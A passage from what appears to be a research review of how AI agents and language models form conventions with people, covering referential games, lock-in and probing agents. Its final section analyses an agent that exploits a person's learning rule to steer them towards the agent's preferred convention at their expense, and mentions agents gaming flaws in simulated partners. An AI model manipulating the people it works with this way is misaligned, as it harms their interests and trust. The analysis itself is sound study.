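A larger uncertainty is whether people behave like level-1 partners. These partners are trained as best responses to three programs that never give way, so they have good reason to wait and follow. Nobody fitted them to recordings of people. A person may want a particular salad, try to lead in one round and follow in the next, or grow attached to a recipe that has worked before. In the bottle study described earlier, 4 of the 16 people paired with the adaptive robot never steered towards its choice.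 NestRL's agent can work with partners who always insist, at least in the foraging game, but people who insist only some of the time may be harder for it to interpret.

### What happened with 25 people

Biswas and colleagues then tested two of the agents with 25 people recruited online. Each person played two series of five rounds with NestRL's level-2 agent and two with PACE, in varying order. Participants delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of rounds with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). They also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated its adaptiveness at an average of 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.6 for PACE.

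These rates are close to the 82 and 56 per cent that the same two methods achieved with simulated partners. This gives some support to using level-1 partners as substitutes for people, although similar averages can hide differences in how people played. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because there were so few participants. The reported test implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 51 percentage points for the difference between the agents.

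The study doesn't separate the effect of the training regime from that of the architecture. PACE trained with fixed partners, but unlike NestRL it also learns to identify its training partners and earns extra reward for doing so. The training partners are the more likely explanation, because in simulations PACE's success rose from 56 to 83 per cent under nested training. But the human study included neither PACE with nested training nor NestRL's network with the original training. Either would have shown more clearly what adapting training partners contributed.

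It's also unclear who adapted to whom. Delivery rates rose over the five rounds with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE, and the difference was significant. Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person, but people were learning too. An agent that usually starts first gives them something definite to follow, and they may have become better at following it.

Their practice could have encouraged this. Before the main test, everyone played one practice round and two series of five rounds with rule-based agents, and the instructions warned that an agent might prefer a different recipe. If these agents behaved like the level-0 programs, people were prepared in much the same way as the level-1 partners and may have learned to wait and follow. This would favour an agent that leads over one that follows. People who had practised with a more accommodating agent,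 or with another person, might have led more often and done better with PACE.

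## Can language models stand in for people who form conventions?

People in a repeated reference game can use any words they like, but CHAI's simulated players choose from a handful, and most of the partners in the last two sections send no messages at all. A language model is an obvious candidate for a partner that talks, because its training on human text covers many of the ways people describe things. A program can make the model adapt either by changing its weights (the numbers set in training) after every turn, or by leaving the weights alone and putting a record of the earlier rounds in the model's input.

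### Changing the weights during a game

Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, changed the weights. They started with a neural network that writes captions for photographs and used it as a listener. On receiving a message, it picks the photograph for which that message would be the most probable caption. After each turn, the program learns which photograph the speaker meant and adjusts the weights in a few small steps to increase, roughly,

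log P(u | o) + log P(o | u) − R

where u is the message and o is the photograph. The first term makes the message more probable as a caption for the right photograph. The second makes it fit that photograph better than the others in view. R is a penalty that grows as the network's captions for unrelated photographs move away from what they were before the game.

The program also trains on parts of each message. After a success with "two men are sitting on a bench", it trains on "two men" and "a bench" to prepare the network for a shorter description later.

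This procedure approximates the Bayesian update in CHAI. The weights before the game represent an estimate of how people in general use language, and the adjusted weights represent an estimate of how one partner uses it. But the network keeps a single estimate, while CHAI keeps a probability for every lexicon.

Fifty-seven people described photographs to this listener over six rounds. Each person had a set of four that were hard for the network to tell apart. The listener's accuracy rose from 37 to 93 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Hawkins and colleagues then gave the same messages to a copy whose weights never changed, and its accuracy stayed only slightly above chance. The improvement therefore came mainly from the listener's learning rather than from people finding words it could already interpret. Because the copy received recorded messages, we can't tell from this test whether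 people would have tried harder if they had been talking to it.

Playing a game with one set of photographs lowered the network's accuracy on other sets by 10 per cent without the penalty R and by 2 per cent with it. A simulated partner of this kind also needs a separate copy of the changed weights for each agent it meets. To use some of its experience with strangers, the program would also have to update the starting weights, but more slowly. The researchers leave this to future work.

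### Reading the history instead

Current language models can read long transcripts, so a simulated partner can now adapt without any training during the game. The program adds each message, pick and correct answer to the prompt, and clears this record when the partner is supposed to be a new person. But the model may ignore the record, or use it in ways that people don't.

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models. Each model described four similar photographs over six rounds to a GPT-4 listener. Given only the rules of the game, none became more concise. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer messages in later rounds and kept introducing new words, while IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated their first message for each photograph.

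Hua and Artzi then made the instructions more explicit in stages:

| Added instruction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Give as much information as the listener needs and no more | GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages but kept changing the words |
| Make messages shorter as the game goes on | Gemini did so too, and all three still changed their words |
| Also reuse words from earlier messages, and keep the shortest one | All three shortened their messages and settled on stable wording |

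IDEFICS and LLaVA seem to have learned a bias toward repetition. For each of 54 recorded games between people, the researchers made a second version in which the speaker repeated the first-round messages throughout. Both models gave the repetitive version a higher probability than the real one for all 54 games.

The models did better as listeners. When GPT-4 was given messages from the recorded games, its accuracy rose from 89 per cent in the first round to 91 per cent in the last. Without the history, its accuracy fell from 88 to 84 per cent, because the later messages were shorter and harder to understand on their own. GPT-4 and Claude reached 100 per cent in a simpler version, where the photographs appeared once and kept the same labels, but there they could look up which label went with a similar message last time without examining the photographs.

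The recorded speaker in these tests is a fixed partner, because its messages get shorter whichever photographs the listener picks.

### Training a speaker with a simulated listener

Training can produce the shortening that the 2024 models lacked. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker based on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights, by having it play with a simulated listener based on the same model. The procedure has five steps:

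1. **Set up a game.** The program chooses four images and plays five rounds, so each image is the target five times.
2. **Try four messages.** On each turn, the speaker writes four candidate messages for the target. The listener picks an image for each candidate separately.
3. **Find the best one.** The program selects the shortest candidate that led to a correct pick. It marks this message as better than every candidate that was longer or that failed.
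4. **Continue the game.** The program draws one of the four candidates at random and adds it to the history with the listener's pick.
5. **Train the speaker.** After 500 games with photographs, or 400 with tangrams, training adjusts the speaker's weights to make the better message in each pair more probable.

Suppose the candidate messages have twelve, seven, four and two words, and the listener misunderstands only the two-word message. The four-word message then ranks above each of the others, because this ranking always places a successful message above a failed one and uses length only to choose between successful messages. CHAI makes a similar trade-off between brevity and informativeness, but it needs a parameter for how much brevity matters.

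The speaker learns to get briefer as the game goes on because short messages fail more often at first, before the listener has a history to draw on. The training includes no instruction to get briefer, since the program never compares messages from different rounds.

Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the speaker with people, in 63 games with photographs and 60 with tangrams. Over a game, the speaker's messages became 41 per cent shorter for photographs and 29 per cent shorter for tangrams. Listeners' success rose by 27 per cent with tangrams. For photographs, the paper's abstract gives a rise of 15 per cent and its introduction gives 16 per cent. The results section plots the curve but doesn't state a figure.

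A speaker trained only for success was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 per cent over the game. With a speaker trained only for brevity, simulated listeners' accuracy on photographs fell to near chance. Rewarding both success and brevity therefore seems necessary to produce short messages that work.

In the last round, people also responded faster to the speaker trained for both than to the one trained only for success. Part of this difference may be reading time. In the questionnaires, people who had played with photographs showed no clear preference between the speakers.

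### What a listener with fixed weights can teach

The simulated listener's weights stay the same during these games, but it can still adapt because its input includes the whole history. This adaptation is enough for the speaker to learn that a word from a successful description can often be used on its own next time.

The speaker also gets no practice in answering questions or adopting a name that its partner proposes, because the listener only picks images. All the games with photographs use the same listener, whereas people differ in how much they remember and how readily they accept a new name. The researchers trained that listener on synthetic games made from captions that people had written for single photographs, so its training data included no examples of two people getting used to each other.

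The program is also limited because it compares only messages from the same turn. It ranks a short message that works now above a longer one that introduces a name, even if that name would save words for the rest of the game. Combining this listener with long-term rewards like LILI's might teach a speaker to use longer messages early to establish a convention, but Vaduguru and colleagues didn't try this.

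If the listener finds the correct image only slightly more likely than another, the program also rewards the vague message as if it had been clear. A person who felt equally unsure might pick the other image.

### People paired with GPT-5

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners swap roles as speaker and listener after every turn, so each could pick up the other's wording, whereas in Vaduguru and colleagues' study the same partner always spoke. Pairs described ten tangrams over five rounds. The listener picked a figure without asking questions, and both players then saw whether the pick was right. The first experiment used data from 109 students, some paired with each other and some with GPT-5. The researchers also paired GPT-5 with a copy of itself.

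| Pair | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Words per message, first round | Words per message, last round | Shared wording, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 | About twice the human figure |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Between the other two | About 30 | 0.30 |

Shared wording measures the overlap between a pair's successive descriptions of the same figure. It is the number of distinct words that appear in both descriptions, divided by the total number of distinct words across the two.

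The GPT-5 pairs learned from their history. They misunderstood each other on almost half the figures at first, then reached 86 per cent accuracy in the second round. If they had succeeded only because two copies of a model think alike, they should have done well from the start. They settled on stable descriptions that worked, so these count as conventions. People save time and effort by writing less, but neither the rules nor the prompt gave GPT-5 a comparable reason to shorten its descriptions.

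Mixed pairs improved too, but they ended below the level where human pairs began. One likely reason is that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68 per cent of descriptions compared the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater. In GPT-5 pairs, only 5 per cent did so, and most descriptions listed triangles and other shapes or combined such a list with a comparison.

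GPT-5 also showed no clear tendency to keep descriptions that had worked with people. In most combinations of speaker and listener, speakers changed their description of a figure less after a correct pick than after a wrong one. When GPT-5 was speaking to a person, the difference was not significant (p = 0.307). Keeping what worked is a basic part of forming a convention, so this could account for much of the gap.

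### A prompt that makes GPT-5 sound human

To test whether style was the problem, Jones and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to compare figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. A description that began as "leaping dancer" and a list of triangles might end as "leaping dancer". In the second experiment, 39 people played with this version, 39 played with the original, and 32 pairs of people played together.

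Messages in the mixed pairs were now as short as those between people. The mix of comparisons and geometric descriptions also looked much more human, and GPT-5 kept more of its wording after a success. Its partners took it for a person 59 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the original version.

Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = 0.04) but still far below that of human pairs. Shared wording was also lower than in human pairs, and the new prompt did not raise it significantly. But two copies of GPT-5 with this prompt reached high accuracy with short, stable names. That result is less independent than the others because the researchers had adjusted the prompt based on games between copies of GPT-5.

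Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures as well as the ability to repeat what worked. "Leaping dancer" is only useful if both players see a dancer in the same figure. Alternatively, GPT-5 may just be bad at reading tangrams. Two copies would make the same mistakes and could settle on a description that fits the figure poorly and would mislead a person. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but either one is a problem for a developer who wants a simulated human listener.

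### Why another study found no conventions

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, reported worse results for model pairs. Their players matched photographs of twelve baskets over four rounds. One player was the speaker throughout, and both could type as much as they liked. The 32 human pairs started at 80 per cent accuracy and finished above 90, using fewer words each round. The 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 copies fell from 92 to 77 per cent. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds.

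When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. Some of this decline occurred because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which had little to do with conventions. Some people asked the model questions at first but gave up when the answers didn't help.

Researchers from both teams tried to explain the disagreement in a joint follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, using the baskets and five rounds. One prompt instructed the speaker to be concise but informative. The other, adapted from Jones and colleagues' humanlike prompt, required the shortest possible descriptions and only one or two words in later rounds.

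With the general prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and these numbers fell only modestly over the game. The demanding prompt cut the averages by 63 and 76 per cent, respectively. GPT-5.5 used 59 words to describe all twelve baskets in the first round and 33 in the last, or fewer than three words per basket. Every content word in its last-round descriptions had appeared in the previous round's, and its accuracy was 97.5 per cent. GPT-5.2's descriptions also became brief, but its accuracy in the last round was lower, at 92.5 per cent.

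Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that prompting accounts for the conflicting results, and it does explain the differences in message length. However, the two original studies already agreed that models don't shorten their messages much unless told to, since GPT-5 pairs with the original prompt still used 56 words in the last round. The studies disagreed more about accuracy, which rose to 99 per cent in one and fell to 77 per cent in the other. Prompting can't easily explain this difference, because accuracy was high with both prompts in the follow-up.

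A change in what the models could remember seems a better explanation. In the original basket study, the models could read earlier messages but could no longer see the pictures from earlier rounds. The follow-up kept those pictures in the prompt and marked which placements had been right, so a model could connect an old description with the basket it referred to. The follow-up had no condition without the pictures, so this explanation still needs a direct test. If it is correct, how a language model learns across rounds depends partly on what the developer's program keeps in the record of earlier rounds.

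Since Hua and Artzi's tests, models have become better at keeping short descriptions accurate over a game with many pictures, but they still need training or explicit instructions to shorten their descriptions. GPT-5.5 was the latest model available for the follow-up, and newer models may behave differently.

### Shared words without a shared history

A large overlap in wording can also be misleading, because two copies of a model may choose the same words without learning them from each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, checked for this in a tangram game with 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies and recordings of 42 human pairs. They built artificial pairs by combining one pair's description of a figure with another pair's description of the same figure at a similar point in the game. Both players had described the figure before, but never to each other.

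If partners develop their own names, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones. Among people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, 98 per cent of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair. GPT-5's descriptions of the figures also stayed about the same length throughout, while people shortened theirs.

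This measure was unlikely to detect a convention between GPT-5 copies even if they had formed one. Their turns averaged about 59 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 7 for people, and two descriptions that long will almost always share a phrase. The GPT-5 games were also short because the program stopped them as soon as a speaker gave away a figure's label, so a pair referred to each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. Jones and colleagues' longer games show that copies of GPT-5 can learn from each other, even if they would use much of the same wording with any other copy.

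Artificial pairs are still useful for checking that simulated speakers use different names in different games, as people do. If every copy of a model settles on "tall cylinder" for the same basket, an agent can memorise that name and never learn to find out what a particular partner calls it.

### Replacing one person in a pair

A good stand-in should replace one person in a human pair without making the other person's task harder. Jones and colleagues came close to testing this with mixed pairs, and GPT-5 failed on accuracy. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other. With the humanlike prompt, the replacement would look successful by message length, but accuracy was still much lower than in human pairs.

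The length curve is weak evidence here because the developer wrote it into the instructions, much as a programmer might script a speaker to drop words on a schedule. Unlike such a script, the prompt in the basket follow-up allowed longer descriptions if the partner kept getting it wrong. To test how much the model responds to its partner, a developer could run the same game twice, changing only whether the listener understood a particular description, and compare what the speaker does next.

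Simulated listeners need a similar check. Zeng and colleagues cite a test of open models on a corpus of tangram games. The models improved quickly when they could see relevant history, but their errors corresponded poorly to people's errors on the same turns. An agent trained with such a listener may learn to avoid descriptions that people would understand and rely on ones they wouldn't, even if the listener's average accuracy looks similar to people's.

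The same is true of models from different companies. In the original basket study, Zeng, Li and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy in the final round was 8 per cent when GPT-5.2 was the speaker and 63 per cent when Claude was. Each combination played at most two games, so these numbers are very rough, but they suggest that a model's success with a copy of itself is a poor predictor of its success with a different partner. Testing a simulated person with several kinds of model would be a cheap first step before recruiting people.

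A partner can fall short of this standard and still be useful for training. Vaduguru and colleagues' listener was a narrow imitation of a person, but training with it made the speaker briefer and more successful with real people. Their task was easier in some respects, because there were only four images to choose from and the person never had to write anything. The speaker mainly had to learn when a short message would work, and a listener that could use the history was apparently realistic enough for that.

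Some tasks need partners who readily adopt other people's wording, or who resist it. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) uses prompts to create such partners for a game in which players each describe the same image and earn more when their descriptions are similar. One prompt gives the model a strong preference for reusing its partner's phrasing, and another tells it to keep its own across rounds. These correspond roughly to high and low adaptability. Two models with the first prompt might keep swapping descriptions, like the two eager followers in the salad game, so a developer would probably want a mixture of both types.

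Real people also differ in whether they settle on consistent wording. In Vaduguru and colleagues' recordings of human speakers, 9 of 30 who described photographs and 6 of 12 who described tangrams were still changing their wording substantially in the last two rounds. The samples are small, and the cutoff between consistent and inconsistent speakers is somewhat arbitrary. Even so, a simulated population in which everyone settles on a short name would leave an agent unprepared for people who don't.

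## When does a pair stay with a poor convention?

A pair can settle on a convention that works every time but is worse than another they could both use. Lock-in means staying with the worse convention because neither partner will accept the short-term loss from switching. For example, suppose two players choose between a poor option and a good one in each round, without talking. Each gets 1 point if both choose the poor option, 2 points if both choose the good one, and nothing if they choose differently. Once they have settled on the poor option, a player who tries the good one alone leaves both with nothing that round instead of 1 point each.

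Fixed partners can't reveal this problem, because the agent can never gain by accepting a mismatch now for the sake of a better convention later. If the partner always chooses the poor option, an agent that tries the good one earns nothing however long it persists, so it learns in training to choose the poor one too. If the partner always chooses the good option, the agent only has to join in. If the partner mixes the two at set odds, the agent should choose the good option when the partner does so more than a third of the time, and the poor one otherwise.

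### How many mismatches it takes

Suppose the pair has spent n rounds on the poor option, the partner uses fictitious play, and the agent starts choosing the good option. After k more rounds, the partner has seen the agent choose the poor option n times and the good one k times. It expects to earn n/(n + k) from the poor option and 2k/(n + k) from the good one, so it switches once 2k is greater than n. After 10 rounds on the poor option, that takes six mismatches, assuming the partner keeps choosing the poor option when the expected payoffs are equal.

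With R rounds left, leading earns 2(R − k) points and staying earns R. Leading earns more only if R is greater than 2k, and 2k is just over n. In the example, the two choices earn the same with 12 rounds left. With 30 left, leading earns 48 points and staying earns 30.

If the partner switches with probability α after each mismatch, as people do in the bounded-memory adaptation model, the switch takes 1/α mismatches on average. Leading is then worthwhile if more than about 2/α rounds remain. The exact threshold is slightly lower because the end of the game limits the number of mismatches. The threshold does not depend on how many rounds the pair has already played.

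| Rounds already spent on the poor option | Mismatches, fictitious play | Leading pays if more than this many rounds remain | Average mismatches, α = 0.25 | Leading pays if more than about this many remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 20 | 11 | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 51 | 102 | 4 | 8 |

The assumed learning rule therefore determines whether past play locks a pair into a poor convention. The two partners behave identically until the agent starts to lead, so a developer can't use recordings of a settled pair to tell them apart.

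The two cases also call for opposite reactions to failure. With fictitious play, each mismatch brings the partner closer to switching, so an agent that gives up after five of the six required mismatches has taken nearly all the losses and gained nothing. If α is unknown, each refusal suggests that the partner is stubborn, so the agent should become less willing to continue.

A partner that gives less weight to older rounds can leave a poor convention sooner. If a fictitious-play partner counts each round only 80 per cent as much as the one after it, it switches after at most two mismatches, even if the pair has spent a thousand rounds on the poor option. Most of the published CHAI simulations use roughly this rate of forgetting. A simulated partner with perfect memory may therefore make lock-in look much worse than it would be with a forgetful person.

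Leading is also harder to justify when the improvement is small. If the good option gives 1.1 points instead of 2, leading after 10 rounds of fictitious play is worthwhile only if more than 110 rounds remain. For the partner with an α of 0.25, the threshold rises from about 8 rounds to about 44. Many poor conventions are probably only slightly worse than the alternative, and an agent would seldom have enough rounds left to gain from replacing them.

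### Do people get stuck?

People can end up with a poor outcome even when a better one is available to everyone, as van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In their minimum-effort game, each player chooses an effort level, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group. Players earn the most when they all choose the highest effort, but any effort above the group's minimum is wasted. Groups quickly dropped to the lowest effort.

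*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) describes the players as uncertain only about each other's choices, so ignorance of the payoffs doesn't explain why they got stuck. But low effort is the safe choice in this game because it pays the same whatever the others do, whereas neither option in the matching game is safe. Later experiments also tended to find higher effort in smaller groups, so these results may exaggerate how often two people would get stuck.

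In a related game, earnings depended on the median effort instead of the minimum. Groups soon settled on the median from the first round, so early history appears to have decided the convention. The economist Al-Ubaydli offers another explanation for such patterns. Cautious players might choose a poor option at first and keep choosing it because they remain cautious. They would do the same even if they forgot every earlier round, whereas fictitious-play partners would be easy to lead once their tally of past choices was cleared.

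A milder example comes from conversation. Partners who have said "loafer" to tell one shoe from several others may keep saying it when only one shoe is left and "shoe" would do. Brennan and Clark (1996) attributed this to a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement between two people about how to think of an object. The extra detail takes little effort, and a sudden change of name might make the listener wonder whether the speaker means something else.

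Some of this persistence may have nothing to do with the partner. In a later picture-matching experiment, speakers kept using needlessly detailed descriptions even after changing partners halfway through. A name that a speaker would use with anybody is a personal habit, not a convention as defined here, and a partner's willingness to change would not by itself remove it.

### What replacing a set of names costs

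The best measurements of how much changing conventions slows people down come from Weber and Camerer's experiment on company mergers, *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003). They gave pairs of students the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one student described eight of them in a set order, and the other had to pick them out as quickly as possible. The students swapped roles after every round, and faster rounds earned them more money.

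One pair first described a photograph by mentioning three people, two computers, some charts, the men's ties and the woman's hair. The pair later called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called it "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 95 in the tenth and 48 in the twentieth.

The researchers then merged two pairs. One student became the permanent speaker for their old partner and a listener from the other pair, and the fourth student dropped out. In the first merged round, the average time jumped to 130 seconds. The old partner slowed down too, because the speaker had to explain names the two already shared. For example, one pair had named a photograph after a professor who taught them both, but the newcomer had never heard of him.

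All 11 merged groups were slower in their first five rounds together than the original pairs had been in their last five. In the next five rounds, the merged groups averaged 61 seconds, compared with 52 before the merger. Five control groups that had three members from the beginning were about as fast as the pairs, so the extra listener doesn't explain the slowdown.

Neither pair's names were clearly worse than the other's, so this experiment did not test lock-in. It does suggest how much time a change can take. Over ten rounds, the merged groups took about 340 seconds longer than they would have at the old pace. If two partners lost that much time adopting names that saved them 5 seconds a round, they would need about 68 rounds to make it up. This estimate is rough, because a pair that changes its own names together might learn the new ones faster than a newcomer does.

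Before the merger, people also underestimated how long the merged group would take. They predicted an average of 69 seconds per round, but the actual average was 86. About three quarters of the predictions were too low. Afterwards, according to Weber and Camerer, participants blamed the members of the other firm more than the difficulty of combining two sets of names.

### Training an agent to look for something better

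An agent can avoid some lock-in by finding out early what its partner is able to do. *ConventionPlay*, by Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, trains an agent to do this. Like NestRL, it trains agents in levels, but its level-1 partners can each follow only some of the conventions. The procedure in the October 2026 version has four steps:

1. **Produce conventions.** The program trains 30 or 40 level-0 agents separately through self-play. Each ends up with a single convention.
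2. **Sort them.** It pairs every agent with every other and records the scores. Agents that do well and badly with the same partners go into the same group, and each group counts as one convention. The researchers specify how many groups to look for.
3. **Train followers.** Each level-1 partner practises with agents from at least two of the conventions, but never all of them.
4. **Train the final agent.** The level-2 agent practises with both the level-0 agents and the followers, without knowing which kind of partner it has.

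The agent can't always insist on the convention with the highest reward, because its partner may be unable to follow it. The agent has to try a promising option, watch for a reaction, and fall back on another if none comes. *ConventionPlay* calls this probing. The April 2026 version of the paper shows recorded paths from a simulated meeting task in which the agent heads for the most valuable meeting place and then for the second most valuable, at which point its partner follows.

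The sorting step also corrects a bias in the training population. Self-play tends to find some conventions more often than others, and people may not favour the same ones. In a separate test where one convention was easy to discover and the others were much harder, giving each convention equal weight raised the agent's score by up to 40 per cent. The test partners were also spread equally over the conventions, so the gain would be smaller with real partners who mostly shared one convention.

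### What probing gains and costs

The April text covers two tasks, and the October text adds a third, Task-Relay. In the matching game, the players choose among eight options for 20 rounds. In the rendezvous game, they must meet at one of six landmarks, and they earn nothing until they do. In Task-Relay, two workers build an object in one of five ways, such as welding or riveting. Only one worker can hold the object at a time, and changing tools takes time, so one should prepare the next tool while the other works. In the rendezvous game and Task-Relay, the agent probes and leads within a single round.

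The researchers ran each task both with equal payoffs for all conventions and with unequal payoffs. The table gives each agent's score as a percentage of the highest possible score with the same partner. The comparison column shows the best of seven other agents in each row, which is a demanding standard. The *ConventionPlay* figures are for the version that sorts conventions by clustering.

| Task and payoffs | Adapting partners, best other agent | Adapting partners, ConventionPlay | Fixed partners, best other agent | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay |
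|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game, all equal | 73 | 87 | 96 | 94 |
| Matching game, all different | 64 | 81 | 95 | 86 |
| Rendezvous, all equal | 99 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| Rendezvous, all different | 75 | 91 | 88 | 97 |
| Task-Relay, all equal | 85 | 86 | 91 | 84 |
| Task-Relay, all different | 18 | 67 | 61 | 63 |

With adapting partners, ConventionPlay does much better than the other agents when conventions bring different rewards. The researchers also claim that the agents do equally well when all conventions bring the same reward, because any shared convention is then equally good. The rendezvous scores support this claim, but the matching game scores, 87 per cent against 73, do not. Even when all conventions are equally good, the agent still has to find one that its partner can follow.

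The clearest example is Task-Relay, where four of the seven comparison agents scored below 10 per cent with equal payoffs and adapting partners. The researchers attribute this to a deadlock between two followers, which can lower a pair's score far more than a poor convention would.

Probing lowers the agent's reward when the partner can't change. In the matching game with unequal payoffs, most of the comparison agents took one to three rounds to join a partner fixed on the worst option, while ConventionPlay tried other options for three to six. The researchers put the typical loss with fixed partners at 0 to 5 per cent, using raw rewards. Measured against the best reward possible with each partner, the loss in this game was 9 points. Raw rewards understate the loss because they give little weight to partners with poor conventions, with whom the agent probes longest.

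The April version reported no such loss. Its agent scored 60 per cent with fixed partners in the unequal matching game, compared with 48 for the best comparison agent. That version used three random seeds instead of five, fewer comparison agents and a different way of choosing what each follower could do, so the scores are not directly comparable. The later test is more thorough, and one would also expect some loss from an agent that uses rounds to experiment.

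Only the April text reports how the agent did when paired with a copy of itself in the unequal matching game. It scored 60 per cent, while the best comparison agent scored 92 per cent with its own copy. Two players who both try to lead may keep probing each other, so a person who also has ideas about how to improve things could be a difficult partner for this agent.

### Partners with a fixed repertoire

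The researchers made the adapting partners in the table with the same procedure as ConventionPlay's training followers, but from a separate set of conventions. Sharing a procedure probably favours ConventionPlay. The researchers also wrote some followers by hand. In the matching game, such a follower repeats a default option until it sees the agent choose one particular alternative, then stays with that alternative for the rest of the game. With these partners and unequal payoffs, ConventionPlay scored 51 per cent, barely ahead of the best comparison agent's 49. Finding the one alternative among seven can take many of the 20 rounds. ConventionPlay's lead was larger in the rendezvous game (78 against 63) and in Task-Relay (68 against 28).

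In another test, followers adapted for a set number of rounds and then committed to their latest choice. ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the leading comparison agents when followers committed early, but increasingly better than them when followers stayed flexible for longer. If people become attached to a convention as they use it, an agent should probe early.

None of these partners can learn a convention outside its repertoire. The April text describes the partner's policy as "fixed but potentially multi-modal", meaning that it contains several ways of playing and can't gain more. Such a partner still adapts, but the agent has no reason to teach it a new convention. A person who doesn't respond to an unfamiliar convention at first might learn it after ten attempts, but an agent trained with these partners would probably have given up by then.

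The tests also start every game afresh, so the agent never inherits a poor convention that the pair has used for a long time. They show that the agent can often avoid settling on a poor convention. Whether it could lead a partner out of an established one depends on how that partner weighs the past, and fictitious play and a constant chance of switching lead to very different outcomes. No people took part in either version of the study.

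### When a poor convention is worth keeping

The calculations so far count only points in the game, but switching also takes effort. If that effort is equivalent to losing C points, leading in the two-option game is worthwhile only if more than 2k + C rounds remain. Each extra round on the good convention makes up for one point of effort, so 20 points of effort postpone the break-even by 20 rounds.

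Lost trust is more serious, because more rounds may not make up for it. Suppose that after each mismatch, the person stops working with the agent with probability q, and otherwise switches with probability α. The chance that they eventually switch instead of leaving is

(1 − q)α / (q + (1 − q)α)

Success doubles the points per round and the person leaving reduces them to zero, so leading can be worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one half. With an α of 0.25, that requires q, the chance that the person leaves after a mismatch, to be below 0.2. If q is higher, the agent should keep the poor convention even if the game will never end.

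Nobody seems to have measured q for people and agents, but it is unlikely to be zero. In the bottle study, people had less trust in a robot that always pursued the better bottle than in one that sometimes gave way. The merger experiment suggests that a person may also agree to a change because they expect it to be easy, then blame the agent when it isn't. SILI's reward for keeping the partner stable would discourage an agent from taking such risks.

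The agent may also be wrong about which convention is poor. A developer defines its score, and may have counted the seconds a task takes but not how tiring or awkward the task is for the person. A person who resists the supposedly better convention may know something the score leaves out, or that convention may mainly benefit their partner.

An agent that can talk can find out more easily whether the person will switch, because it can propose the change before acting on it. In the table-carrying study, people were more willing to follow a robot that gave instructions than a silent one. If the person agrees at once, the pair avoids the mismatches that a silent agent needs to make its intention clear. But they may still have to learn the new convention. The speakers in Weber and Camerer's merged groups took several rounds to get close to their old speed, even though they could say whatever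 they liked.

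## What happens when each side exploits the way the other learns?

The partners in the last section gained or lost together, so an agent that led its partner to a better convention helped both. But two sides often want different conventions. For example, a delivery robot and a warehouse worker may have to settle who waits at a narrow aisle, and each saves time if the other waits. An agent that has learned how its partner adapts can then use this knowledge to benefit itself and leave the partner worse off.

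An agent trained with a simulated partner may exploit a flaw in the partner's learning rule that people don't share, which raises its score in training but helps little afterwards. It may also learn something true about people and use it to steer them towards whatever suits the agent. People can also choose their actions to influence an agent that is learning from them.

### An agent that insists on its favourite

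Suppose an agent and a person each choose A or B in every round, without talking. If both choose A, the agent gets 2 points and the person gets 1. If both choose B, the scores are reversed. If their choices differ, neither gets any points. They both choose B for n rounds, and then the agent starts choosing A every round.

If the person uses fictitious play, after k rounds of this they expect to earn 2n/(n + k) from B and k/(n + k) from A, so they switch once k is greater than 2n. When both players preferred the new option, just over n/2 mismatches were enough.

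With R rounds left, insisting earns the agent about 2(R − 2n) points and staying on B earns R, so insisting is better for the agent if more than about 4n rounds remain. It always lowers the pair's total, because every match is worth 3 points to the pair on either option and the 2n mismatches lose about 6n points. The table shows the payoffs after 10 rounds on B, when the person switches after 21 mismatches.

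| Rounds left | Agent's points if it stays on B | Agent's points if it insists | Person's points if the agent stays | Person's points if it insists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 18 | 60 | 9 |
| 42 | 42 | 42 | 84 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 158 | 200 | 79 |

If the person holds out for B as well, both get nothing until one of them gives in.

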